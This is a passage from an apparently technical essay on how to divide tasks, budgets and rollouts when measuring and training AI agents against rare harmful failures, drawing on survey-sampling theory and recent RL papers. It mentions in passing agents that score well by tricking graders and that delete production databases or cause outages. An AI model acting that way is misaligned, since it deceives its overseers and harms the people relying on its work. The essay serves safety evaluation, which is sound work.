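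A minimum quota adds little to the overall error when few groups are small. Molefe and Clark also tried a minimum of 113 people per canton, enough to keep each canton's relative error to 8% or less. When they gave no separate priority to the national figure, this minimum raised their weighted measure of error by about 4% in the worst case and by 1.4% or less in the others.

The same is true for the invented agent. Suppose the company reserves 100 tasks for infrastructure and divides the other 900 by Neyman's rule. The next table compares this with other ways of splitting 1,000 tasks, including an even blend of proportional and equal allocation. It also includes a rule from Hait, who shows that if a company needs a valid interval for every category and adds those intervals up, the best split is roughly proportional to (WS)^(2/3).

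| Split | Infrastructure tasks | Standard error for infrastructure | Variance of overall failure rate, relative to Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman | 5 | 6.3 points | 1.00 |
| WS to the power 2/3 | 21 | 3.1 points | 1.06 |
| Square root of W | 58 | 1.8 points | 1.16 |
| Neyman with a floor of 100 | 100 | 1.4 points | 1.10 |
| Half proportional, half equal | 130 | 1.2 points | 1.24 |
| Equal relative precision | 605 | 0.6 points | 4.2 |
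| Severity-weighted, v = 1,000 | 655 | 0.5 points | 5.5 |

The floor gives infrastructure more tasks than the square-root rule does and loses less overall precision, because it reallocates only as many tasks as that category needs. It is also easy to explain to someone who knows no statistics. It is probably the best starting point for a company that is worried about one or two rare categories and can't agree on severity weights.

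A floor of 100 is arbitrary unless it comes from a precision requirement. Choudhry, Rao and Hidiroglou (2012), in *On sample allocation for efficient domain estimation*, reverse the usual problem by limiting the relative error for each stratum and for the population, then searching for the smallest sample that meets all the limits. If the company accepted a relative error of 25% for infrastructure and 50% for the other three categories, it would need 784 infrastructure tasks and 128 others. Someone still has to set the limits, but a manager may find it easier to decide how wrong an estimate can be than how many mistaken payments equal one outage.

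### When a category has no observed failures

In practice, the company would run a pilot and put the observed failure rates into the formula. If the pilot includes 50 infrastructure tasks and the agent fails 2% of the time, there is a 36% chance that it fails none of the 50. The estimated failure rate is then zero, and so is the estimated S. Neyman's rule assigns the category no further tasks, and a severity weight of 1,000 doesn't change this because it multiplies zero.

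But 50 tasks without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of about 6%. If each task fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n tasks is (1−p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the rule of three, a 95% upper limit of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 tasks without a failure, the limit is about 1%.

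Drug regulators rely on the same rule when a feared side effect hasn't appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make an unseen side effect look more frequent than it is. The limit is the highest rate that the data don't rule out, so a company that uses it as an estimate will tend to oversample the categories it has tested least. That may be reasonable as a precaution.

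Smoothing makes the estimate less extreme. One common method, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the data, so k failures in n tasks give an estimate of (k+1)/(n+2). With no failures in 300 tasks, the estimate is 1/302, or about 0.33%. The next table shows what share of the following sample would go to infrastructure if its severity weight were 1,000 and the other categories' rates stayed the same.

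| Infrastructure tasks so far, no failures | Upper limit, 3/n | Share using the limit | Smoothed estimate | Share using the smoothed estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 76% | 1.9% | 65% |
| 300 | 1% | 57% | 0.33% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 30% | 0.03% | 20% |

The observed rate would give infrastructure a share of zero in every row. With either correction, infrastructure keeps a substantial share that shrinks as clean results accumulate. The amount of imaginary data to add is another judgement, but it has a fairly small effect. Adding half a failure and half a success after 300 clean tasks would change the share from 44% to 36%. Smoothing does not replace a severity weight. With every v equal to 1, the smoothed estimate after 50 clean tasks only returns infrastructure to its original 0.5%.

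The upper limit also helps the company decide whether it has tested enough. After 300 infrastructure tasks without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%, which would add 0.1 to the expected damage per task. The other three categories together contribute 0.285, so infrastructure failures the company has never observed could add about a third to that figure. Reducing the 0.1 to 0.01 would take 3,000 tasks without a failure.

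These limits also assume that the grader catches every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of zero events to ask how thorough the detection methods were and how many patients the study included. If the company's grader misses half of all infrastructure failures, 300 clean verdicts allow a true failure rate of about 2%, which is the invented agent's rate.

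## What environments cost and how cost enters the rule

The splits so far divide a set number of tasks, but a company has a budget to divide, and some tasks cost far more to build than others. Cheaper tasks give more precision per dollar, so cost should affect the split, though less than one might expect.

### Why the price enters as a square root

Let c be the cost of one task in a category and B the whole budget. The company still wants the lowest variance, Σ W²v²S²/m, but now the total cost, Σ cm, has to equal B. With a multiplier λ on that constraint, setting the derivative for each m to zero gives

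−W²v²S²/m² + λc = 0

so m = WvS/√(λc). The budget fixes λ, and the result is cost-weighted allocation:

m = B × (WvS/√c) / Σ WvS√c

The variance is then (Σ WvS√c)²/B. SAS's *The SURVEYSELECT Procedure*, the manual for a survey-sampling program, gives the same rule without severity weights. It adds that the split that minimizes variance for a given cost also minimizes cost for a given variance. *Index-Assisted Stratified Sampling for Online Aggregation* (2026) derives the rule again for database queries, where the cost of drawing a record varies between strata.

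Suppose two categories have the same W, v and S, but tasks in one cost four times as much. The more expensive category gets half as many tasks, and therefore twice the money, because returns diminish. One more task reduces the variance by about W²v²S²/m², so with half as many tasks, the next one reduces it four times as much, which offsets its fourfold cost.

Dividing by the full price instead of its square root overcorrects and gives the same variance as ignoring prices altogether, (Σ WvS)(Σ WvSc)/B. If prices differ by a factor of four between categories, either mistake raises the variance by at most 12.5%. The limit is 37% for a factor of ten, and for a factor of 100 the variance can triple.

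A category's share of the money is proportional to WvS√c, so doubling the price of its tasks changes that share as much as doubling the variance of their outcomes. *Adaptive Monte Carlo via Bandit Allocation* (Neufeld, György and colleagues, 2014) similarly compares simulation methods of different speeds by multiplying variance by cost. By this measure, a task design that costs twice as much is worth buying only if it cuts the variance by more than half. The comparison assumes that both designs give the right answer on average, but a cheap replica may not if the agent behaves differently in it.

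### From six cents to $300,000

Most of the people Barber and Denain asked about prices said a task costs $200 to $2,000. A few complex software engineering tasks cost $20,000. For whole environments, *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that website replicas cost about $20,000 each and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. A faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack costs much more, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned figures around $300,000. *Don't build an RL environment startup*, by the newsletter writer andersonbcdefg, reports that labs sometimes pay millions for clones of Salesforce and the project tracker Linear.

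Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, gave a similar figure in November 2026 and explained that American labs pay the premium to keep their training recipes confidential and to stop Chinese labs from buying the same products. If a developer on a fixed budget pays four times as much for every task, the best split doesn't change, but the standard error doubles. A developer that would welcome safer agents from its competitors has less reason to pay for exclusivity.

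Reported costs are much lower when language models write the environments. *EnvScaler* (2026) reports about $1 per environment and $0.06 per scenario (roughly a task). *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) reports a total of $302.12 for 1,118 environments, one for each task. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports $4.10 per environment with one generator and $0.18 per task with another.

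Part of the gap reflects differences in quality. A commercial price covers engineers, subject experts, and repeated checks that the agent can't get a high score by tricking the grader. A researcher at one lab complained to Barber and Denain about buggy website clones that are no use for training. About 17% of the GUI-GENESIS environments failed the system's own checks, but GUI-GENESIS kept the last version of each so that its task set would match the one used for comparison.

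He et al. adjust for quality by dividing the price of synthetic data by its worth relative to real data. When the two were mixed equally, a synthetic environment was worth 0.71 of a real one and a synthetic task 0.54, so the adjusted prices are $5.77 per environment and $0.33 per task. Synthetic data is still very cheap at these prices, but the adjustment holds only for an equal mixture. At about three synthetic tasks to each real one, the agent's success rate was 5% below what real tasks alone achieved. For environments, the same drop occurred at about nine to one.

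Almost all these prices are for environments that teach agents to do useful work. Safety tasks may cost more, because someone has to build a plausible way for the agent to do damage and a grader that detects when it does.

### A million dollars of tasks

Suppose the invented company has $1 million to spend on tasks for measuring its agent. A payment task costs $200, a leak task $500, a destructive-action task $1,000 and an infrastructure task $2,000. These prices are also invented, but they are within the range Barber and Denain's interviewees gave. The table applies the cost-weighted rule first with every severity weight equal to 1, then with weights of 1, 3, 10 and 1,000.

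| | Price | Tasks, every v = 1 | Share of money | Tasks, severity-weighted | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | $200 | 2,444 | 49% | 157 | 3% |
| Leaks | $500 | 561 | 28% | 108 | 5% |
| Destructive actions | $1,000 | 219 | 22% | 141 | 14% |
| Infrastructure | $2,000 | 6 | 1% | 387 | 77% |

Without severity weights, the standard error of the overall failure rate is 0.52 percentage points. If the company spent the same million on Neyman's original split, which ignores prices, the variance would be 12% higher, and with a proportional split it would be 16% higher. So in this example the company gains more from accounting for prices than from accounting for the standard deviations, which reduced the variance by only 3.5% when every task cost the same.

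With the severity weights, infrastructure gets 65.5% of the tasks if all tasks cost the same. Its share falls to 49% when prices differ, but those tasks use more than three quarters of the money. An infrastructure task costs ten times as much as a payment task, which reduces the number of infrastructure tasks relative to payment tasks by a factor of only 3.2, while a severity weight of 1,000 raises it by the full factor of 1,000. An error in a severity weight therefore distorts the split much more than an equally large error in a price.

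### When one environment hosts many tasks

The calculation assumes that the company can buy each task separately. In practice, it may need a mock bank before it can have any payment tasks. *Another Solution for Some Optimum Allocation Problem* (2022) gives the standard survey cost function as a fixed overhead plus a cost for each person surveyed. The company can subtract this kind of overhead from its budget before applying the rule. If each of the four categories needed one $20,000 environment, the company would have $920,000 of its $1 million left to spend on tasks, and it would get 8% fewer tasks in each category.

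But this would put about 2,250 payment tasks in a single mock bank, and any quirk in that bank could affect all of them. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview many people in one village. The United Nations' *Household Sample Surveys in Developing and Transition Countries* explains that such clustering generally reduces costs and increases variances. Interviewers travel less, but neighbours tend to give similar answers.

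Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, ρ. Here it is the correlation between the agent's outcomes on two randomly chosen tasks from the same environment. It is 0 if sharing an environment makes no difference, and 1 if the agent always fails either every task in an environment or none of them. With b tasks per environment, the variance is 1 + (b−1)ρ times what the same number of independent tasks would give. Each environment is therefore worth

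b/(1 + (b−1)ρ)

independent tasks, which never exceeds 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.1, the 2,250 tasks in the mock bank are worth about ten independent ones.

The company therefore needs several environments per category, and has to decide how many tasks to put in each. Let F be the cost of an environment. With b tasks it costs F + bc in total, so the cost per independent task is

(F + bc)(1 + (b−1)ρ)/b

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives the best number of tasks per environment:

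b = √[(F/c) × (1−ρ)/ρ]

The R function *clusOpt2*, by Valliant, Dever and Kreuter, computes this kind of two-stage optimum. They cite a 1953 textbook by Hansen, Hurwitz and Madow. In Aliaga and Ren (2006), the best number of interviews per cluster likewise depends on the cost ratio and the correlation. Much of the cost of a new cluster in their surveys comes from listing its households before choosing whom to interview.

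Suppose a website replica costs $20,000, each task costs $500 and ρ is 0.1. The cost ratio is 40 and (1−ρ)/ρ is 9, so the best number of tasks per environment is √360, or about 19. The next table shows what $1 million buys at these prices.

| Tasks per environment | Environments | Tasks | Equivalent independent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| 10 | 40 | 400 | 211 |
| 19 | 33 | 627 | 224 |
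| 40 | 25 | 1,000 | 204 |
| 100 | 14 | 1,400 | 128 |

Anything from 10 to 40 tasks per environment does nearly as well as 19. With 100 tasks per environment, the company owns more than twice as many tasks in total but learns much less from them.

The company probably has only a vague idea of ρ. The best number of tasks would be 63 at ρ = 0.01 and 6 at ρ = 0.5. A pilot can estimate ρ only if it covers several environments, however many tasks it includes, because ρ rises as failure rates differ more between environments than chance would produce.

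The formula depends only on the ratio of the two prices, so it gives a similar answer for environments that cost thousands of times less. The ratio is about 17 for EnvScaler and about 23 for He and colleagues. With ρ at 0.1, the formula gives 12 and 14 tasks per environment, respectively. Actual collections have roughly similar averages. *EnvSched* (2026) lists one system with 953 tasks in 85 environments, or 11 each, and gives EnvScaler about 7,000 scenarios in 191 environments, or 37 each. Loye and colleagues' safety environments averaged 29 tasks. None of these teams appears to have used the formula, and all were building environments for training, not measurement.

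The two stages fit together neatly. At the best b, an independent task costs

(√(Fρ) + √(c(1−ρ)))²

and this figure takes the place of c in the cost-weighted rule. For a $500 task in a $20,000 environment, it is about $4,350. The table below repeats the million-dollar example with these adjusted prices, assuming that every environment costs $20,000, hosts only one category and has a ρ of 0.1.

| | Tasks per environment | Environments, every v = 1 | Environments, severity-weighted |
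|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 30 | 23 | 2 |
| Leaks | 19 | 8 | 3 |
| Destructive actions | 13 | 5 | 5 |
| Infrastructure | 9 | 0 | 18 |

Paying for environments raises the standard error of the overall failure rate from 0.52 to about 1.8 percentage points. Without severity weights, the rule allocates less than a fifth of an environment to infrastructure, so the company builds none and never tests for the failures it may fear most. With severity weights, infrastructure gets 18 of the 28 environments. But if each of those 18 had to be a $300,000 replica, the company could afford at most three, and a formula that treats the number of environments as continuous would help little.

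A developer can save money by letting categories share environments. For example, one mock company with email, a database and a cloud console could host leaks, deletions and outages. *CrossEnv* (2026) combines environments, so that a pool of 100 yields 51,566 candidate tasks. Building the pool took about 206 million tokens, or roughly 4,000 per candidate, not counting the work of turning candidates into finished tasks. But sharing means that one faulty environment can distort the results in several categories at once. The variances then no longer simply add up, which the derivation requires them to do.

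### Building once and drawing many times

Building a task and drawing it for a rollout have different costs, so a single c can't represent both. A developer can use one task for thousands of rollouts, and Kourabi and Patel describe environments as a one-time purchase that labs reuse for later models. A polling company, by contrast, has to pay for a new interview each time it wants another answer.

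*Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) estimates what a lab spends on using a task after buying it. It assumes that a rollout takes 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, the public price of xAI's Grok 4, so each rollout costs $7.50. With 64 rollouts per task, a training run costs $480 per task. If the lab uses the task five times across its research and production runs, the total is $2,400. The paper concludes that labs should be willing to spend a few thousand dollars on building each task, since a bad task wastes that compute.

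The authors work at Mechanize, which sells environments, so they have a financial interest in the conclusion. The estimate also depends on several high inputs. It uses 500,000 tokens per rollout, which was a forecast for a year later. Typical rollouts at the time took about 100,000 tokens, which would bring the total down to $480. A public price also includes the seller's margin, so it overstates the cost for a lab that runs its own model, unless the lab could have sold the same computing time to customers. The estimate assumes 320 rollouts per task, while Loye and colleagues used only 24.

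Still, the estimate suggests that building a task and using it can cost similar amounts. Spread over 320 rollouts, a $2,000 infrastructure task costs $6.25 per rollout to build, and a $200 payment task costs $0.63. Adding $7.50 of computing per rollout brings the totals to $13.75 and $8.13. This reduces the tenfold difference in price to a factor of 1.7, so a company that knows how heavily it will use its tasks has less reason to avoid the expensive ones.

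The building budget should also take account of what the company already owns. Suppose it has bought the mix without severity weights (2,444, 561, 219 and 6 tasks), then adopts the weights and gets a second million dollars. Leaving environment costs aside, applying the rule to the new money alone would add 387 infrastructure tasks and some in every other category. The best use of the second million is to spend it all on 500 infrastructure tasks, which makes the variance of the damage estimate 16% lower than applying the rule again would. The company already has more payment and leak tasks than a severity-weighted plan for the full $2 million would include. It has fewer destructive-action tasks than that plan (219 rather than 282), but an extra dollar reduces the variance more if it is spent on infrastructure, even after the 500 new tasks.

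Environments also lose value as models improve, according to ChinaTalk, which encourages vendors to sell each one quickly to as many customers as possible. Inc. Russia reports that the chief executive of Halluminate, a startup that sells simulated financial work, estimates that environments must double in complexity every six to eight months to keep improving the best models. He has an interest in frequent replacement, but agents do learn little from tasks they have mastered.

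If tasks wear out sooner than the environments that host them, the best number of tasks per environment falls. Suppose a $20,000 replica lasts for five training runs but its $500 tasks last for only two. Per run, the environment costs $4,000 and each task costs $250. The ratio of environment cost to task cost falls from 40 to 16, which lowers the best number of tasks from 19 to 12.

The square root assumes that the company is measuring something, so that variance falls in proportion to 1/m. If the loss instead falls as m^(−α), the same Lagrange calculation makes the best m proportional to c^(−1/(1+α)), where c is the price, and the square root is the case where α = 1. He et al. estimated α from the success rates of agents trained on mathematics and coding, and found 0.41 for environments and 0.26 for tasks. With these values, if the price is four times as high, the best number of environments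 is 63% lower, or the best number of tasks two thirds lower, whereas the measurement rule would halve them.

Their own calculation favours new tasks over variations on an existing environment, because a new task costs 1/23 as much as a variation. New websites or code repositories improved the agents most, but they were the best purchase only below about $40 each, and labs pay $20,000 for a website. The $40 threshold is based on small models whose rollouts cost a few cents, and would be higher for a lab with more expensive rollouts.

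Once the tasks exist, the money spent on building them is a sunk cost and shouldn't influence how often the company draws them. An infrastructure task that cost ten times as much to build as a payment task is no more expensive to draw, unless its rollouts take longer or need more machines. If the company included building costs in the rule for its training mix, the ratio of infrastructure tasks to payment tasks would fall by about two-thirds, and the company would save nothing.

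## Dividing rollouts to reduce noise in a training step

Once a developer has built its tasks, it has to decide how many rollouts the model makes on each one. The survey analogy is nearly exact for this decision. The training software usually runs a whole batch of rollouts before it changes any parameters, so every failure rate stays fixed while the results come in. The software is also estimating a definite quantity, the gradient it would compute if it could run every task in real use an unlimited number of times.

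Suppose the aim is to maximise the average score over real use. The gradient is then Σ Wg, where g is the gradient for one category. Let σ be the spread of the gradients that single rollouts in the category give, and m the number of rollouts. If the rollouts are independent, the variance of the estimated gradient is

Σ W²σ²/m

A gradient has one component per parameter, so its variance here means the sum of its components' variances. The formula is the same as for a survey, with σ in place of S, so Neyman's rule follows as before and the best m is proportional to Wσ.

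### Weighting back

Suppose a team draws infrastructure tasks 20% of the time, although they make up only 1% of real use. It can multiply each infrastructure rollout's contribution to the gradient by 0.01/0.20, or 0.05, and every other rollout's by 0.99/0.80, or about 1.24. On average, the update points in the same direction as if the team had drawn tasks in proportion to use, so the objective stays the same and only the noise changes. Pollsters do the same when they interview extra people in a small region and then give each of them less weight in the national figure.

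If the team skips this step, it changes the training objective. Infrastructure then counts for 20% of the objective, as if it had a severity weight of about 25 and every other category had a weight of 1.

A safety team usually wants the second effect. If it samples infrastructure tasks 20 times as often as users request them, it is probably worried about outages, and weighting back cancels the added emphasis. Weighting back can also make the gradient noisier. If σ is proportional to S, oversampling the invented agent's infrastructure tasks and then weighting back gives 24% more variance than Neyman's split, because a fifth of the rollouts go to a category with only 1% of the weight.

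But it is better to change the objective openly. A team that leaves an oversampled batch unweighted gets a severity weight of 25 whether or not anyone thinks 25 is right. If the team writes down its severity weights first, it can choose the draws separately. With the earlier weights of 1, 3, 10 and 1,000, infrastructure should count for 81% of the objective. The severity-weighted rule allocates it 65.5% of the rollouts, so each infrastructure rollout needs a weight of 0.81/0.655, or about 1.23. Weighting the rollouts is appropriate here because the team has already set its objective and is only choosing the draws that estimate it best.

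Whether extra rollouts on a task change the objective also depends on how the software averages them. If it averages within each task and then across tasks, a task with 16 rollouts counts as much as one with 8, but its gradient is less noisy. If it pools all the rollouts, the first task counts twice as much. The advantage formula also affects the objective. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that different ways of weighting rollouts maximise different functions of the success rate. For example, training only on correct answers found by repeated sampling comes close to maximising the logarithm of the success rate, which favours tasks the model rarely solves.

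*Informed Masking* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which write text by filling in masked words. It compared weighted and unweighted versions of a training method that masks some words more often than others. The paper attributes the method's gains to the choice of words to mask, which both versions share, rather than to the change in objective. This is some evidence that better sampling can help without a shift in priorities, though for harm categories the team may want that shift.

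A weight also can't help a group whose advantages are all zero, because multiplying zero by any weight still gives zero. Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025) make this argument about hard mathematics problems in *Reinforce-Ada*. They want rarely solved problems to count for more, but a larger weight does nothing when a small group contains no correct answer. They therefore apply some of the emphasis through extra rollouts and the rest through the weight.

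### Predicting the noise from the failure rate

To use Neyman's rule on rollouts, a developer needs σ before it has run them. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* derives it from the failure rate for two relatives of GRPO. Dr. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. RLOO compares each rollout with the mean of the other rollouts on the same task. With scores of +1 and −1 and n rollouts on a task, the variance of the task's gradient is

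Dr. GRPO: 4τ²p(1−p)(n−1)/n²

RLOO: 4τ²p(1−p)/(n−1)

Here τ measures how much rollouts differ in how strongly they affect the parameters, apart from their scores. Both variances are proportional to p(1−p), which is S². The derivation assumes that a rollout's score is uncorrelated with the strength of this effect. It also uses only the length of each rollout's gradient, not its direction, so the result is a convenient proxy for the full variance.

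The Dr. GRPO formula gives a variance of zero at n = 1. A single rollout's reward always equals the group mean, so its advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it. VIP, the method built on these formulas, requires at least three rollouts per task because very small groups seldom contain both outcomes.

At each training step, VIP first predicts the success rate p for every task in the batch. It turns the text of each task into a list of 384 numbers, so that tasks with similar wording have similar numbers. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an unknown value from known values nearby, then uses these lists to predict p. The predictions start at 50% for every task. After each batch, VIP replaces the predictions for the tasks just attempted with their observed success rates and adjusts the predictions for similar tasks.

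VIP then divides the rollouts to minimize the sum of the predicted variances. For RLOO, it sets aside one rollout per task and divides the rest by Neyman's rule, so that n − 1 is proportional to S, within a minimum and a maximum. It rounds the results down and assigns the leftover rollouts one at a time, each to the task where it reduces the variance most. The category share W does not appear in the formula because every task in the batch counts equally, and common categories already supply more of the tasks. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar formula for whole groups of tasks, in which each group's share multiplies its variance per rollout.

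Suppose a batch has a budget of 32 rollouts and contains one task from each of the invented agent's four categories, and VIP predicts the failure rates correctly. The RLOO rule gives 9 rollouts to the payment task, 7 to the leak task, 11 to the destructive-action task and 5 to the infrastructure task. This reduces the variance by about 12% compared with giving each task 8 rollouts.

The tests of VIP used three small models, two rollout budgets and two years of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Adding VIP to Dr. GRPO or RLOO raised average accuracy in 19 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in three. The largest gains came with RLOO, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on the 2024 problems rose from 3.4% to 9.7% with an average of eight rollouts per task. VIP also helped a 3-billion-parameter model learn to use a search tool, raising its exact-match score on one set of questions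 from 20% to 23.2% with Dr. GRPO and from 10.4% to 17.6% with RLOO. VIP's calculations added about 1% to the training time.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the rule itself. Replacing VIP's allocation with a cruder heuristic called "inverse variance" still gave 4.9% on the 2024 problems, compared with 3.4% for the even split. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so differences of a point or two may mean little.

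VIP's predictor could also be less accurate on agent tasks, because the instruction may reveal little about the risk. For example, "Free up some disk space" can be harmless or destructive depending on the folder. A predictor for harm tasks would probably need a description of the environment as well as the request.

### Charging for long rollouts

VIP treats all rollouts as equally expensive, but an agent that reads 40 files before acting uses far more computing time than one that replies at once. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DUET*, put this into the rule by setting the budget in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. If L is the expected length of a rollout on a task and B is the token budget for one step, they minimise Σ σ²/n subject to Σ nL = B. The solution is

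n = σ/√(λL)

This is cost-weighted allocation with length as the cost. This cost belongs in a rule for dividing rollouts because it recurs with every attempt, unlike the price of building a task.

DUET estimates σ from past results. After each step, it multiplies every rollout's advantage by the log-probability that the model gave to that rollout, then takes the standard deviation of these products over the task's rollouts. It uses a running average of these standard deviations as the estimate the next time the task comes up. At half the usual budget, every task starts with four rollouts, and the allocations then range from 1 to 32. The method needs at least two passes through the same tasks, so it would suit a run like Loye and colleagues' safety training, which makes three.

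The second half of DUET decides when to stop a rollout. It cuts off most rollouts that run well past the usual length without producing an answer. Discarding all of them would bias training against slow problems, so by default it lets 5% of them continue to the end and again weights back, multiplying their contribution by 20.

DUET only partly corrects for differences in the number of rollouts per task. Its published formula doubles the weight of each rollout from a task with half the average number of rollouts, but does not reduce the weight of rollouts from tasks with more than the average. A task with twice the average number therefore counts about twice as much in the update as an average task, if its rollouts are of typical length. This shifts the objective somewhat towards the tasks DUET samples most.

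Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems. With half the rollout budget, DUET reached 62.1% on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 56.8% for GRPO on the full budget, and trained 2.51 times as fast. VIP reached 58.6% on the full budget. These scores come from the best checkpoint of a single run. At the end of training, averaged over three runs, half-budget DUET scored 60.1% and full-budget GRPO 58.4%, which reduces the gain from 5.3 points to 1.7. With Llama-3.2-3B, half-budget DUET only matched GRPO on MATH-500 and was about three points worse on an easier set of problems.

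Neyman's rule also accounts for only part of the gain. In a test at half the budget, GRPO scored 56.4%, the allocation rule alone 61.7%, the stopping rule alone 61.3%, and the two rules together 62.1%.

A comparison of two ways to estimate the noise may be the most useful result for a safety team. Hu and colleagues replaced DUET's running estimate of σ with p(1−p), computed from past verdicts. The final MATH-500 score was 60.5% with the replacement and 60.1% without it, a difference well within the variation between runs, but the replacement's average over seven benchmarks was lower. Training already produces the verdicts, so a team could try this kind of allocation without measuring gradients.

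That shortcut doesn't match the theorem, though. Under the theorem, the number of rollouts, n, should be proportional to σ, which in VIP's analysis is proportional to S, but p(1−p) is S squared. *How to Allocate, How to Learn?* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also proves that n should be proportional to σ, but its method, DynaMO, makes n proportional to an estimate of p(1−p), with a minimum and a maximum for each task. Before the minimum applies, a task with a 2% failure rate would get 28% as many rollouts as a task with a 50% failure rate if the rule used S, but only 8% as many if it used S squared. DynaMO raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B over six mathematics benchmarks from 29.0% to 32.7%. It also adjusts how strongly individual tokens affect the update, so the allocation may account for only part of that gain.

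### What happens to rare failures

These experiments used mathematics, code and search tasks, on which the models both succeeded and failed fairly often. Filtering guaranteed this in some of the training sets. Xiong and colleagues, for example, removed problems that the starting model never solved or solved more than about three times in eight. *TRACE* (2026), which also divides rollouts between tasks, comes closer to testing agents because it includes function calls. But a wrong function call in such a test is only a wrong answer, while a safety team may be training against failures that happen once in a thousand attempts.

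The next table shows how Neyman's rule treats tasks with different failure rates, if σ is proportional to S and the tasks are otherwise alike. A mixed group contains both safe and unsafe rollouts.

| Failure rate | Rollouts relative to a 50% task | Chance that a group of 8 is mixed | Chance that a group of 64 is mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 60% | 57% | almost 100% |
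| 2% | 28% | 15% | 73% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 0.8% | 6% |

The rule takes rollouts away from the tasks that need the most rollouts to produce a failure. Suppose two tasks share 16 rollouts, one with a 50% failure rate and the other with a 0.1% failure rate. VIP would reduce the 0.1% task to its minimum of three rollouts. That task would then show a failure about once every 330 times it came up, compared with about once every 125 times if each task got eight rollouts.

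Rules that learn from past results can make this worse. Each silent group lowers the estimated failure rate or the estimated σ, so the rule assigns fewer rollouts the next time. In the same way, a pilot with no failures left infrastructure with too few survey tasks. DUET's estimate falls towards a floor, and its theoretical bound on how much an estimated σ worsens the allocation excludes tasks whose rollouts all score the same.

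Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, go further and penalise such tasks. Their method is otherwise attractive for safety because it adjusts the training mix to improve results on a separate target set, which could consist of the harms a team fears most. It draws a task more often if the task's gradient points the same way as the target's. But it also lowers a task's chance of selection and its number of rollouts with each consecutive silent group the task produces.

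Neglecting nearly solved tasks is sensible in mathematics, where a model that solves a problem 98% of the time has little left to gain from it. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) runs a few pilot rollouts on each problem and drops those the model nearly always solves, on the grounds that their signal is fading. It keeps problems with rare successes, since the model may soon start to learn from them. This rule is less suitable for harm categories, because an agent that avoids deleting the customer database 98% of the time still deletes it once in 50 tasks.

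None of these rules includes a severity weight, and adding one can greatly change the allocation. If training reduced the invented agent's infrastructure failure rate to 0.1%, a severity weight of 1,000 would still give that category 30% of the rollouts, compared with about 0.1% without severity weights. But 30% of a 1,024-rollout batch is only 307 rollouts, and nearly three quarters of such batches would contain no infrastructure failures. In those steps, the category that makes up 81% of the objective would contribute nothing to the update.

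### Low noise is not fast learning

A developer could reduce the noise to zero by filling every batch with tasks the model never fails, but then no group would produce a gradient and the model would learn nothing. Noise therefore matters only relative to the signal, the gradient that would remain after averaging over unlimited rollouts.

When rollouts are scored 0 or 1 and the scores are not divided by their standard deviation, the signal from one task is p(1−p) times the contrast between the model's behavior in safe and unsafe rollouts. The noise is roughly proportional to √(p(1−p)/n). If the contrast is equally strong in every task, reducing the failure rate from 50% to 2% lowers the noise to 28% of its former level and the signal to 8%, so the gradient is harder to learn from even though it is less noisy.

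Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, restores part of the signal. In very large groups, the signal at a 2% failure rate would be 28% of the signal at 50%. In groups of eight it is about 11%, because in most groups all the rollouts get the same score and produce no signal. A theorem in *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026), similar to Bay and Yearick's result, limits the gradient from one group to a constant times the standard deviation of the group's scores.

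To get the same signal-to-noise ratio in every task, a developer would have to make n proportional to 1/(p(1−p)), which is almost the reverse of Neyman's rule. To match a 50% task with 8 rollouts, a 2% task would need 102 and a 0.1% task about 2,000. Neyman's rule gives the most precise total over all tasks, while the other rule gives each task a gradient clear enough to use by itself. A precise total is still useful because it lets the developer take larger steps that still improve the objective. But if infrastructure counts for 1% of the objective, even a perfect estimate of the total will do little to reduce outages. Neyman's formula also doesn't account for how quickly training reduces failures in each category.

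Some evidence suggests that sampling until rare failures appear improves accuracy. One version of Xiong and colleagues' method samples up to 32 rollouts per problem, stopping once it has enough right answers and enough wrong ones. It then trains on four of those rollouts, split as evenly as possible between right and wrong. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained this way averaged 47.6% accuracy, against 45.3% for GRPO with groups of four and 47.3% with groups of 16. A version that waited only for right answers reached 46.1%. The gap between the two versions widened late in training, when wrong answers had become rare.

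The search made each training step on that model take 2.8 times as long as with ordinary GRPO, and after about 300 steps the number of rollouts per problem rose again as mistakes became harder to find. The even split also changes the objective. If the model fails 2% of the time and half the rollouts it trains on are failures, the update is about 25 times as large, on average, as the task's true gradient. A safety team might welcome that emphasis, but it should be aware that using an even split introduces it.

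With a limit of 32 rollouts, the developer would see at least one failure 48% of the time if the agent fails in 2% of rollouts, but only 3% of the time if it fails in 0.1%. For failures that rare, it is probably more efficient to write tasks that provoke them more often, such as a cleanup job in which the production database has a misleading name, than to raise the limit. These tasks do not represent real use, so the developer would need other tasks to measure how often the agent fails in practice.

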